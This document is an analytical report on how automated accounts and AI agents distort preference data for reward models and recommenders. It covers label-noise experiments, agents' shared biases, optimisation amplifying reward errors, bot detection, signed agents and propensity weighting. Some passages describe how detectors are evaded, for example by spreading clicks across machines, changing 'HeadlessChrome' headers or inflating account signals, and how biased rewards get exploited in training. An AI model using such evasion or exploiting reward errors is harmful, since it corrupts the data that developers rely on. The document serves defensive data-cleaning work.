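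Replacing a grade with a random one does less harm than flipping it. Three of the seven grades favour the wrong answer and one is a tie, so replacing 25% of the grades reverses only about 11% of the preferences. Moving a grade by one step never reverses a preference, which helps to explain why the model scored 84.6% even when every grade had moved.

In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) flipped 10, 20 or 50% of labels. Their model, also called PaTaRM, is a language model that writes its own grading criteria for each prompt and then grades the answer. Its best RewardBench accuracy was slightly higher with 10 or 20% of labels flipped than with none, while a Bradley-Terry model's declined. With 50% flipped, the Bradley-Terry model fell to chance, and PaTaRM dropped and then partly recovered. They also tested a generative model that compares two answers directly. Its accuracy started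 at 81.4% and finished at 86.5% with clean labels, 87.2% with 20% flipped and 49.9% with 50% flipped.

PaTaRM's recovery can't have come from the labels, because labels flipped half the time contain no information about which answer is better. Jian and colleagues attribute it to averaging over several gradings, which helped the model keep a ranking ability it had learned earlier. This kind of prior knowledge helps a reward model tell a correct answer from an incorrect one, but it helps less with the particular tastes of a product's users, which the model has to learn from the log.

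| Experiment | Corruption | Equivalent share of comparisons made by coin-tossing bots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, DeBERTa | 16.3% flipped | 33% | margin halved |
| Wu, DeBERTa | 30% flipped | 60% | accuracy down 4.5 points |
| Wu, Gemma | 32.6% flipped | 65% | margin halved |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | 25% replaced | about 25% | 84.3% → 80.4% |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | 50% replaced | about 50% | 84.3% → 75.7% |
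| Jian and colleagues, direct comparison | 20% flipped | 40% | 86.5% → 87.2% |
| Jian and colleagues, direct comparison | 50% flipped | 100% | chance |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in units and measures. Margins shrink long before accuracy does, so a tolerance based on one can't be compared with a tolerance based on the other. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty. Wu's DeBERTa started only about 17 points above chance accuracy, compared with 34 for the ordinal model. Each lost about a quarter of its lead over chance, DeBERTa at the equivalent of 60% random bots and the ordinal model at 50%. The direct-comparison model did better, but it was already at 81.4% before it was trained on any of the noisy labels.

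Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, found that models trained this way deteriorated markedly as the share of flipped labels rose to 40%. The most robust variant also used an outside reward model for guidance. That reward model was trained on the same family of safety data but without the flipped labels, so the variant's success is weak evidence about learning from a log with no clean source.

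### Bots with consistent tastes

Random flips pull every preference towards a tie but never past it. Bots that agree with each other can pull it past the tie. Suppose people click product A in 12% of sessions and product B in 10%, while bots click A in 10% and B in 60%. If bots account for a fraction ε of sessions, the log shows these click rates:

A: 0.12(1 − ε) + 0.10ε

B: 0.10(1 − ε) + 0.60ε

The two are equal when 0.02(1 − ε) = 0.50ε, which gives ε = 0.02/0.52, or one session in 26. Once bots exceed that share, about 3.8%, B ranks first. Collecting more sessions with the same mix only makes the developer more certain of the wrong order. In general, the order reverses when

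ε > people's gap / (people's gap + bots' gap)

where each gap is the difference between the two click rates, and the bots' gap runs the opposite way. The same reasoning applies to pairwise comparisons. The table gives the share of comparisons that bots must make before the less popular response comes out ahead.

| People who prefer A | Bots toss a coin | Bots choose B 75% of the time | Bots always choose B |
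|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | never | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| 55% | never | 17% | 9.1% |
| 60% | never | 29% | 17% |
| 80% | never | 55% | 38% |

Automated feedback first reverses the ranking of answers whose learned rewards are close. Such answers are common in training, where a developer often scores several answers that the same model gave to the same prompt.

Random-flip experiments can't measure this risk, because their errors have no direction. One of Wu's tests comes closer because it chose which pairs to flip by their margins. Flipping the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the preference signal in both reward models, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. The number of wrong labels was the same, so even for flips, the tolerable percentage depends on which labels are wrong.

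Real bots may also concentrate on one subject. If bots make 2% of all comparisons, all of them about headphones, and comparisons about headphones are 4% of the log, then bots make half of the comparisons about headphones. A general benchmark such as RewardBench could easily miss the effect on the learned reward, since few of its pairs are likely to depend on which headphones an answer recommends.

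Flipping labels is a particularly poor way to model bots when reactions are rare. A bot can add a heart, but most messages have no heart anyway. If one message in 1,000 has a heart, flipping 10% of the labels would create more than 100 false hearts for every real one left. A model's tolerance of 10% flips in balanced pairs is therefore almost no evidence of how well it would cope with bots that leave hearts.

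### Evidence that AI agents share tastes

AI agents are likely to have consistent tastes because many users may send out copies of the same model. Every copy has the same quirks, so these don't cancel out in a large log the way individual people's quirks partly do.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI agents shop in a mock online store that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products' positions and asked the agents to choose for a typical person with no particular requirements. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model in 45% of trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it in about 25%. The agents never picked some brands of stapler.

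Position had a large effect too. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the right-hand side. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised Claude's chance of choosing it about fivefold, from 4.5%. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, whereas a "Sponsored" tag lowered it to 8 or 9%.

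The study has no human baseline, and people also favour products near the top of a page. Allouah and colleagues argue that the models differ so much from one another that most of them must differ substantially from people. This is reasonable, but a developer still wouldn't know by how much. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compares agents with people directly, and its agents, playing customers, chose the same product as a human participant in only 1.3% of cases. Two people choosing from a large catalogue might rarely match either, so the low figure doesn't prove a difference in taste. The agents also put something in the cart in every session, which may matter more for a log than their choice of product.

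Without instructions, agents also tend to choose cheaper products. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), they chose headphones at the 9th percentile of price on average, and milk at the 28th. A recommender trained on these choices could infer that its users want the cheapest headphones, even though the users never mentioned a budget.

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, measured how page design affects agents' choices. They sent 3,600 agents, based on six models including GPT-5.4, through a simulated grocery shop, where each agent made six choices between two products. In some sessions the shop preselected one product, the target, and in others it indicated that other shoppers preferred the target. With neither nudge, agents chose the target about half the time, as expected, because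 each product was the target equally often.

| Shop's nudge | Agents without reasoning | Agents with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 49% |
| preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| product other shoppers preferred | 96% | 98% |

More reasoning made agents somewhat less likely to accept the preselected product and slightly more likely to choose the one marked as popular. Halimeh and colleagues report that the agents responded more strongly than people did in the experiment the study adapted. The design averages out any preference for particular products, so these figures measure only the influence of the interface. That influence can still mislead a recommender. If it marks the product it ranks highest as popular, agents will choose that product almost every time, and the logged choices will appear to confirm the ranking.

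Sellers can exploit such tendencies through the text they write. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) added a sentence to one of two matched products and raised its price until the agent chose it only half the time. When GPT-4o chose between headphones, "Recommended by audio experts" offset a 19.8% higher price, while a claim that few were left offset only 1.6%. For Claude Sonnet, which was more sensitive to price, the expert endorsement offset only 1.6%. At equal prices, six added sentences each won at least 95% of GPT-4o's choices, although the price increases they offset ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A choice rate near 100% can therefore hide large differences in how strongly an agent prefers something, much as pairwise accuracy hides changes in a reward model's margins.

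These preferences can change from one version of a model to the next. When Allouah and colleagues switched from a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash to the official release, its preference moved from the bottom row to the top. All of these experiments used models that newer ones have since overtaken, so a developer can't just subtract the published biases from a current log. The experiments also concern shopping, and none of them measured which chatbot answers an agent would copy or give a heart reaction.

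When Allouah and colleagues told agents to prioritise price, the agents became much more sensitive to it, but some position bias remained. A click by a delegated agent can therefore reflect both its user's wish to save money and its model's bias toward the top row.

### Why optimisation enlarges a small error

A reward model with a small error may still rank most answers correctly. The error matters more when a language model is trained against that reward model, because training favors answers that score highly, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

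The simplest example of the effect is picking the highest-scoring of several answers. Suppose each score is the sum of the answer's quality, with a standard deviation of 1, and an independent error, with a standard deviation of 0.5, both normally distributed. The top answer's score then exceeds its quality by 0.23 on average when there are four answers, and by 0.52 when there are 64. The top answer's average quality still rises, from 0.92 to 2.10 above that of the average answer.

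Wu ran this kind of selection on 200 prompts, with up to 64 answers each, using a reward model trained on the original labels as the judge. The gain in quality shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and disappeared at 50%. But every corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of answers increased, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady progress. Using the clean model as the judge probably exaggerates the advantage of clean labels, but it can't explain why the corrupted models' own scores rose.

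Errors with a consistent direction are worse, because a language model can learn to produce whatever earns the undeserved points. Recall that developers usually maximise the average score minus β times the drift from a reference model. The best solution to that problem gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × exp(score / β)

If the reward model gives answers with some feature an extra δ points, the odds of producing that feature are multiplied by exp(δ/β).

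Suppose people don't care whether an answer contains a table, but AI agents always choose the one that does, and agents make 5% of the comparisons. Answers with tables then win 52.5% of the time against answers without them, which gives them a reward bonus of log(0.525/0.475), or 0.10, compared with a margin of 1.39 for an answer that 80% of people prefer. If 1% of the reference model's answers contain tables, and answers with and without them otherwise score alike, the best solution at β = 0.05 has tables in 7% of answers. At β = 0.02, it has them in 60%. Meta's models trained on heart reactions similarly learned to add farewells, though that habit came from people.

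Repeated training compounds the error. If the developer uses the new model as the reference for another round at β = 0.05, and the bonus stays at 0.10, the share of answers with tables rises from 7% to 36%. A third round under the same conditions raises it to 80%. Real training may not reach the optimum these figures assume, but it pushes the model in the same direction.

Bots that choose at random can make this worse, even though they have no preferences. Adding them to the log shrinks the margins that reflect human preferences. It doesn't shrink the bonus for tables as long as agents that prefer tables still make 5% of the comparisons, because people were already indifferent to tables. If the human margins halve, the developer has to halve β, from 0.05 to 0.025, to improve quality as much as before. The share of answers with tables then rises from 7% to 36% in a single round.

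## Detecting automated accounts and deciding which to exclude

The obvious defence is to remove automated records before training, as search engines have done for about two decades. Their methods mostly rely on bots acting faster, for longer or more mechanically than people, but an AI agent in an ordinary browser may do none of these. Some agents also act for real users, so even a developer who could detect every agent would have to decide which agent records to keep.

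### How search engines found bots

Buehrer, Stokes and Chellapilla (2008), in *A Large-scale Study of Automated Web Search Traffic*, sampled about 100 million requests that a large search engine received on one day in August 2007. They used cookies to tell users apart and looked for two kinds of evidence of automation. The first was activity beyond a person's physical limits, such as sending requests too quickly or from distant cities at almost the same time. People rarely sent more than seven requests in ten seconds. In one case, 428 requests with the same cookie came from 38 cities within four hours.

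The second was habits that bots of the time happened to have. Some sent their queries in alphabetical order or at regular intervals, and one searched almost entirely for stock symbols of three or four letters. Most bots never clicked, including one that sent 56,281 queries. A few clicked on nearly everything, and others clicked only on chosen targets. Those last bots are the most dangerous to a reward model. They are also the hardest to detect from clicks, because their overall click rate can look normal.

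Buehrer and colleagues ranked the features by information gain, which measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. The number of queries ranked highest at 0.70, compared with 0.39 for the variety of search terms and 0.36 for the peak request rate.

The study's best classifiers were correct on 95% of 320 hand-labelled sessions. One of them missed 11 of the 131 automated sessions and wrongly flagged 6 of the 189 human ones. This assumes that "positive" in the results means human, the only reading that fits the totals. But automated sessions made up 41% of that sample. In a log where they make up 4%, the same error rates would mean that about 45% of the flagged sessions came from people. The real figure could be higher or lower, because an algorithm had picked the sessions that were easiest and hardest for it to classify.

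Duskin and Feitelson had no labels for the AOL log, so they gave special weight to behaviour that is nearly impossible for a person, such as sending 15 different queries within a minute. They classed any user who crossed one of these "strong" thresholds as a bot, even if every other measure pointed to a human. If a user crossed none of them and the measures conflicted, they left the user unclassified. The strong thresholds raised the share of users they classed as bots from 0.27% to 0.58%. No equivalent test can prove that a user is human, since a bot can always slow down. Query length and time of day were useless for telling bots from humans because both were about the same for the two groups.

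An operator can keep each machine under any activity threshold by spreading clicks across many machines. Buehrer and colleagues mention Clickbot.A, a network of over 100,000 infected machines, each with its own network address and a limit of twenty clicks. The network could produce two million clicks without high activity on any one machine. This is why Yu and colleagues designed SBotMiner to look for groups of users who behave alike.

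Similar behaviour is now weaker evidence that one fraudster runs a group of accounts, because copies of the same AI model share the same quirks. A thousand accounts that behave alike may instead belong to a thousand unrelated customers of one AI company.

Training a classifier doesn't avoid these problems, because the labels it learns from can be biased. Kang and colleagues (2010), in *Large-scale bot detection for search engines*, collected labels with CAPTCHAs and simple rules, and warned that the resulting sample was biased. A classifier trained directly on such labels may learn to recognise little more than the bots the rules already catch.

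### Agents in ordinary browsers

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that records how visitors type, scroll and move the mouse. Seven AI browsing agents and 56 students used it to book a flight, shop and post in a forum. The agents included ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Manus, and most finished a task within three minutes. The table compares the study's results, and its account of how such agents work, with the older clues.

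| Clue | An AI agent in an ordinary browser |
|---|---|
| Many requests per day or minute | Mostly gone, since one errand takes a few minutes |
| Requests from implausible places | Gone if the agent runs on its user's computer |
| Unusual browser name or missing browser functions | Mostly gone, since many agents use a standard Chromium browser |
| Mechanical queries | Mostly gone, since the agent writes queries to suit the task |
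| Failing a CAPTCHA | Unreliable, since agents can solve them |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse movement | Still present in 2026 |

Pointer movement and typing were the most useful signals for detecting agents. Every agent's pointer jumped from one click to the next without moving in between. Manus, one of the agents, typed with an average gap of 1.4 milliseconds between keys, and several others pasted their text or filled the field directly. A classifier that used these habits to identify each agent, and to separate agents from people, reached an F1 score of 0.999, where 1 means no errors. With only browser properties such as fonts and screen size, it scored 0.82.

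Those figures come from tasks the classifier had seen in training. When Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria held one task back for testing, the score based on behaviour fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, although adding browser properties kept it above 0.93. The agents also weren't disguised, and their developers could add mouse movement in an update.

Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, tested detectors with only two labels, human and bot. They recorded 1,025 sessions of Claude operating Chrome through Playwright, a common browser-automation tool. Three of the four two-label detectors misclassified between 30% and 39% of these sessions as human. When they added "agent" as a third label, the detectors caught every agent session in all 30 training runs. Replaying recorded human mouse paths didn't help the agents evade detection, because Playwright doesn't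 produce the stream of raw pointer signals that a physical mouse does.

The perfect score probably overstates how well the detector works. The human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, whereas Claude was doing tasks such as reading Wikipedia and filling in forms, so the tasks may account for part of the difference. Choudhary and colleagues also stress that they detected the automation tool, not the AI. An agent that controls the mouse differently might not leave the same trace.

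A developer training a reward model can't recover mouse movements from a log that records only that a message received a heart. The developer has to run the detector during the session and store its result with each record. Phone sessions have no mouse movements to observe.

Few websites try to stop automated visitors. For *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) sent automated browsers to the home pages of 10,000 popular sites in February and March 2026. When Chromium ran without a visible window, 15.2% of the sites blocked it, compared with 7.2% when it ran with a window, as it does on a person's computer. Much of the difference came from the name "HeadlessChrome" in the windowless version's headers. Changing the headers was enough to get past three-quarters of the sites that had blocked only that version.

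DataDome's *State of Bot & Agent Security Report, 2026* says that 3.1% of the sites in the June 2026 test described earlier stopped every test bot that used a real browser. This is compatible with the higher figure of 7.2%, because stopping several kinds of bot is harder than stopping one. Many sites may recognise bots and still let them in, since Gundelach and colleagues found that 46% of sites checked for at least one unmistakable sign of automation. Those sites could still mark the bots' records, which is all that a reward model's developer needs.

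### Whose preference a delegated agent's click expresses

In the earlier example of the Lisbon hotel, suppose the user sets a limit of €120 a night and six hotels qualify. The limit comes from the user, but the choice among the six may come from the user's other instructions, the model's habits or the order of the listings, and the log shows only a booking.

Experiments suggest that agents are much better at following explicit instructions than at guessing unstated wishes. Allouah and colleagues told shopping agents to keep to a budget or buy a given colour or brand, and the newest models of 2025 almost never failed. They then removed the instructions and offered products that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time. Newer models may be better at spotting the best-rated product, but when products differ in ways the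 user never mentioned, any model has to choose by some criterion the user didn't give.

Studies of AI agents that imitate searchers seem to disagree about how well the agents stand in for people. In *Generative Agents Navigating Digital Libraries*, a 2026 study of simulated library users, more than 90% of the documents that agents clicked fitted the profile of the user they were imitating. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compared simulated first clicks on websites with real ones and found the simulated clicks unreliable as a guide. They varied too little and left out human mistakes such as following a misleading label.

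Both results can be true, because a click can fit someone's interests without being the click that person would have made. The 90% figure may also be partly due to the search results, since nearly any document will fit the profile if the results are all similar. A recommender could use agents' clicks to learn that someone is interested in medieval history, but it would be risky to use them to learn which of two good books on the subject that person would prefer.

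How much an agent's choice reveals about the user's preferences also depends on the type of decision. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) places decisions on a spectrum according to how well a person can specify what they want, how easily anyone can verify the result and how much is at stake, with printer paper near one end and films near the other. An agent's purchase of the specified paper is decent evidence that the product met the user's needs, but its choice of film is little evidence of whether the user will enjoy it.

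A developer who can see the instruction a person gave an agent may do better to learn from that than from the agent's clicks. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) argues for this kind of shift, from goals that a system infers from behaviour to explicit goals that it can check. A company that runs both the agent and the product may have the instruction on file and can use it if its privacy terms allow, but the operator of a hotel website usually sees only the agent's visit.

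### The attribution argument in *Behind the Prompt*

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that an outsider can never determine from a single action whether an AI agent acted on its own initiative or on its operator's instructions. Their example is a post on a social network for AI agents. Let z be 0 if the agent wrote the post on its own initiative and 1 if its operator told it to. The outsider sees X, which includes the post's text, timing and community, and the votes and replies it received. The outsider can't see the agent's private instructions.

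For any post that an agent wrote on its own initiative, an operator could have privately instructed an agent to write about that topic, in that style, at that time, and the result could have been the same X. Both values of z are therefore consistent with everything the outsider can see, so a better classifier would not help. The same reasoning applies to clicks, since an operator can tell an agent what to click.

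Zerhoudi and colleagues allow one exception. If an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could have written and sent an instruction, it probably acted alone. A slow response doesn't establish whether it did. Even a fast response isn't conclusive, because the operator may have told the agent in advance to comment on any news about a certain company.

They call their claim a conjecture, and it rules out certainty more convincingly than it rules out informed guesses. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an operator directed an action are

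P(z = 1 | X) / P(z = 0 | X) = [P(X | z = 1) / P(X | z = 0)] × [P(z = 1) / P(z = 0)]

The construction shows that an operator could always have caused X, so P(X | z = 1) is never zero, but it doesn't show that X is equally likely with and without direction. If directed agents post a certain advertising slogan a hundred times as often as undirected ones, the slogan is strong evidence that an agent was directed. Measuring that ratio is difficult because it requires examples where somebody knows the agents' instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues accept that a platform could partly solve this problem by disclosing the instructions.

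On a social network, the worry is that a hidden operator is directing what an agent says. But when an agent shops for someone, that person is the operator, and the developer of a reward model wants to learn their preferences, so whatever the agent does on its own initiative contaminates the data.

### What the Moltbook data shows

Groups of agents can differ in measurable ways even when single actions may be impossible to attribute. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested this on Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026 and whose users are all AI agents. Their data covers 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents from the network's first 12 days.

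They scored each agent on five weighted account signals: a verified email address and a proven link to an owner's outside account (25% each), reputation points (20%), and the ratios of followers to accounts followed and of comments to posts (15% each). The top 40% of agents formed a high tier and the bottom 40% a low tier. The tiers behaved differently; for example, about 52% of low-tier agents were "one-shot" users, compared with 18% of high-tier agents.

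The team then trained a position-based click model to predict upvotes, gradually replacing high-tier agents in the training data with low-tier ones. When low-tier agents made up half the data, the model's AUC (the same measure as AUROC) had fallen from 0.640 to 0.586, which the team describes as an 8.5% drop. Since guessing scores 0.5, the model lost nearly two-fifths of its advantage over chance.

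The data at both ends of the comparison came only from agents, so this result doesn't measure how much adding 50% bots to human feedback would damage a model of human preferences. Mixing any two groups with different habits, including two groups of people, might lower the AUC.

The tiers are also less independent of the votes than they appear. Zerhoudi and colleagues support them by showing that high-tier agents received 1.6 times as many upvotes, but a fifth of the score came from reputation points, which presumably depend partly on upvotes. For a developer, the more useful finding is that easily collected account data can separate groups whose feedback differs in quality, even when nobody knows who directed which action. But once operators learn which signals count, they can verify an email address and link an owner's account to raise their agents' scores.

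### The people a filter removes

Detectors are most likely to mistake heavy users for bots, because high volume is such a strong clue to automation. Duskin and Feitelson think the 7% of AOL users they couldn't classify probably include very active people. A developer who keeps only the users who are clearly human will lose those people.

In the earlier example, people leave 990 hearts on a million chatbot messages and bots leave 500. A filter that removes 70% of bot activity and 2% of human activity leaves 150 automated hearts and about 970 human ones, which reduces the automated share of hearts from 34% to 13%. But if that 2% comes from enthusiasts who leave a fifth of all human hearts, the filter removes 198 human hearts along with 350 automated ones. The automated share still falls to 16%, so a developer who tracks only that share would think the filter had worked well.

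Removing real people from the data can reverse the preference a reward model learns, just as adding bots can. Suppose heavy users make 20% of all human comparisons and choose the shorter answer 80% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 45% of the time. Overall, people choose the shorter answer in 52% of comparisons. Excluding the heavy users lowers the figure to 45%, and the reward model learns that people prefer longer answers.

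The clues that still expose AI agents are also common among people who use assistive software. Someone who navigates with a keyboard or screen reader can activate a link without moving a mouse. Dictation software inserts whole phrases at once, and voice control can jump straight to a button. A detector that has learned to associate these patterns with agents may remove many of these users. The published tests give little idea how many, since one relied on 56 undergraduates and the other on people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse. Excluding them would matter for training, because screen-reader users may strongly prefer answers without wide tables or diagrams made of punctuation marks.

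Some filters remove people because of their preferences. Buehrer and colleagues propose, as one signal of a bot, frequent clicks on results that few other users click for the same query. This may help catch bots, but a developer who cleans preference data this way will also discard people with unusual tastes and then find that the remaining users agree with one another. It is safer to detect bots from signals unrelated to what the user chose, such as how the click reached the browser.

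Developers can measure a filter's false-positive rate on verified people separately for heavy users and for people who rely on assistive software. If the filter removes 60% of screen-reader users, counting each remaining user two and a half times can restore the group's influence, provided the remaining users have similar preferences to those removed. This reweighting is impossible if the filter removes every screen-reader user.

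### Dropping, down-weighting or modelling agents separately

A detector usually gives each record a probability q of being automated, and the developer has to decide what to do with the doubtful ones. One option is to drop every record with q above some threshold. Another is to down-weight the doubtful records, counting each one as 1 − q of a record. A third is to model bots separately, by estimating how they choose and subtracting their contribution.

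If people choose answer A with probability p and agents choose it with probability a, then a group of records with automated share q will show A winning at the rate

m = (1 − q)p + qa

which the developer can solve for the human preference:

p = (m − qa) / (1 − q)

To compare the three approaches, suppose a log has 900 comparisons that clearly come from people, who choose A 60% of the time, and 200 doubtful ones, half from people and half from agents that always choose B. The table shows the developer's estimate of the share of people who prefer A under each approach.

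| Method | Doubtful people choose A 60% of the time | Doubtful people choose A 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60% | 55% |
| Keep everything | 54.5% | 50% |
| Drop the doubtful records | 60% | 60% |
| Count them at half weight | 57% | 54.5% |
| Model agents separately | 60% | 55% |

Dropping the doubtful group works perfectly, but only if the people in it are like everyone else. Down-weighting the group reduces the influence of its people and agents by the same factor, so the estimate always keeps some of the agents' preference for B, along with some of whatever makes those people different. The developer can't tell from the log alone whether the people in the group are like everyone else.

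Separate modelling gives the right answer in both columns, but only because the example assumes the developer knows q and a exactly. If the agents actually chose A 10% of the time and the developer assumed they never did, the estimate in the first column would be 61%. This error is small but grows with q, because the formula divides by 1 − q. The developer can estimate a by running test agents, but has to repeat the tests when the models change.

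The same idea works inside a reward model. The developer adds an input that marks each training record as coming from a person or an agent, trains on both, and sets the input to "person" when scoring answers. The model can then learn what the two groups have in common without attributing the agents' peculiarities to people. This still depends on the marks being right. If a person's record is marked as an agent's, the model treats that person's preferences as evidence of what agents like.

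Several agent categories may work better than one. In a follow-up study, *Classification of Automated Web Traffic*, Buehrer, Stokes and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise subtypes of both human and automated search traffic. To help find new kinds of bot, the system selected sessions for an analyst to label, choosing those with the least certain classifications and those that were most unusual for their category.

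The best choice depends on what the agent was doing. The developer can exclude crawlers and click-fraud scripts, since none of their clicks reflect a user's wishes. Delegated agents are worth modelling separately. For example, the developer can keep a completed booking and discard the forty listings the agent opened before making it. Down-weighting is most useful for accounts that could be either a bot or a very keen person. It requires an estimate of the probability that each record came from a bot, and later methods try to work without that estimate.

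Deletion also has to work by session, not just by account. Buehrer and colleagues describe a cookie whose owner searched for furniture shops for about seven minutes and clicked on four results. The same cookie was then used to send 6,529 queries in three hours without a click. Excluding the whole account would discard the four clicks that a person made.

### Signed agents and proof of personhood

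Detection would be easier if agents identified themselves. Most that do so send a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser or other program making the request, but any program can copy it. Web Bot Auth is a proposed replacement that uses cryptographic signatures. The agent's operator signs part of each request with a private key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. A program without the private key can't impersonate that operator's agent.

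Adoption is patchy. At least four of the seven agents in *FP-Agent* (Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern) didn't use it. DataDome reported in February 2026 that 80% of AI agents failed to identify themselves properly (*agentic threats and industry trends defining 2026 so far*, 2026). The company also visited about 700,000 websites under a false ChatGPT-style name, and 79.7% let the visitor in without a challenge. That result is plausible given how few sites block anything.

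The main objection is that signing is voluntary. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria point out that malicious operators can leave their requests unsigned and that participating agents can choose which requests to sign. A valid signature therefore shows that a record came from an agent, but unsigned records may come from either agents or people.

Honest operators may also have a reason not to sign, because signing may get their agents blocked. When Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria turned on the AI-bot blocking in Cloudflare's free service, it fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus had identified itself. The other six agents completed their tasks. A developer who only wants clean training data can let signed agents use the product normally and store their records separately, so that operators aren't penalized for signing.

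A signature on an agent's request identifies the company behind the agent, but it doesn't show whose preference a click expresses, because the user's instructions stay private. The signed request could in principle include a short statement of which choices the user specified, but a website would have to trust the company to fill it in truthfully.

Proof-of-personhood schemes certify that an account belongs to a distinct human being, instead of trying to detect bots. The best known is World, which scans people's irises and gives them a credential they can use without revealing their names. It had enrolled more than ten million people by 2025, a small fraction of a large chatbot's users. Privacy regulators have objected to the scans, and in March 2024 Spain's data protection agency ordered the company to stop collecting them.

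Such a credential protects a reward model mainly by making it harder for one operator to control many accounts. If each person can have only one credential, an operator who wants 10,000 voting accounts has to recruit, pay or deceive 10,000 people. A developer could also cap how much feedback counts per credential, which would limit the influence of any account that slipped through.

A credential showing that an account holder is human doesn't show who made each click. The holder can hand the account to an AI agent, or rent it to someone else, and the agent's heart reactions will then come from an account verified as human. Requiring a credential would also exclude from the training data people who distrust iris scans or live far from a scanning site, and their preferences may differ from those of the people who enrol.

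## Correcting for position and for missing feedback

Removing bots still leaves position bias and missing feedback in the log. Propensity methods correct for both by giving more weight to feedback that was unlikely to appear, but this can also give more weight to feedback from any bots that got past the filter. Even when bots account for only 2% of sessions in a log, the standard correction can rank a result that nobody wants above one that some people want.

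### Weighting clicks by the chance that someone looked

In symbols, the position-based click model from earlier is

click rate = θ_k × r

where θ_k, the propensity, is the share of people who look at rank k, and r, the item's relevance, is the share of those people who find it appealing. If 5% of people look at rank 10 and the item there appeals to 40% of them, it gets a click in 2% of sessions. Dividing by the propensity recovers the relevance, since 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4. This is inverse propensity weighting, and it makes each click at rank 10 count as twenty.

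Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, used these weights to train a ranker. To score a proposed ranking, they add up the following quantity over all logged clicks:

(item's rank in the proposed ranking) / (θ at the rank where the user clicked it)

The best ranking has the lowest total. On average, this total equals the sum of the ranks of all the relevant items, including those that users never looked at. Only clicked items count toward the total, so the developer doesn't have to decide whether an unclicked item was unappealing or unseen. The method works only if people sometimes look at every rank where a relevant item appears, because weighting can't make up for clicks that never happen.

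Joachims and colleagues tested the method on a live search engine for scientific articles, using 21 days of clicks to train the weighted ranker. They then mixed its results with another ranker's in one list and checked, for each query, whose results got more clicks. The weighted ranker won 87 queries and lost 48 against the engine's hand-tuned ranker. Against a ranker trained on unweighted clicks, it won 95 and lost 60.

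### Estimating how many people look at each rank

The log doesn't record where people looked, so the developer has to estimate the propensities. The most reliable way is to shuffle the results for some users. Every rank then holds equally good items on average, so any difference in click rates must come from position. Ai, Bi and colleagues (2018) object in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* that shuffling puts poor results at the top of the page and requires the developer to repeat the experiment whenever users' behaviour changes.

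Joachims and colleagues ran a milder experiment, in which they swapped the top result with one at a random rank among the first 21 for seven days. If a result gets clicks in 40% of sessions at rank 1 and in 2% at rank 10, people look at rank 10 one-twentieth as often as at rank 1. Only these ratios matter, because multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change the order of the items. The smallest propensity they estimated was about 0.12, so no click counted more than about eight times as much as a click at the top.

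A developer who doesn't want to experiment on users can try to estimate propensities and relevance together from the ordinary log. This is difficult because a click rate is the product of the two. If an item always appears at rank 10 and gets clicks in 0.5% of sessions, perhaps 5% of people look there and 10% of those like it, or perhaps 10% look and 5% of those like it. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) warn in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* that many combinations of values can generally explain the same clicks equally well, but existing methods report only one, with no measure of confidence.

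Ai and colleagues train two models side by side. One estimates relevance by weighting clicks by the inverse of the propensity, and the other estimates propensity by weighting clicks by the inverse of the relevance. Each uses the other's latest estimates, so the propensities can follow changes in user behaviour without a separate experiment.

In *Investigating the Robustness of Counterfactual Learning to Rank Models*, Niu, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of estimate matters. They simulated clicks on two public sets of search results with expert relevance labels, one from Yahoo and one from Microsoft. The table shows the quality of each ranker's top five results, measured by nDCG@5, where 1 is a perfect order.

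| Ranker | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Existing ranker that produced the log | 0.618 | 0.287 |
| Trained on plain clicks (best version) | 0.660 | 0.357 |
| Weighting, propensities estimated from the log | 0.638 | 0.380 |
| Ai and colleagues' joint training | 0.668 | 0.408 |
| Weighting, accurate propensities | 0.699 | 0.413 |
| Trained on the expert labels | 0.715 | 0.442 |

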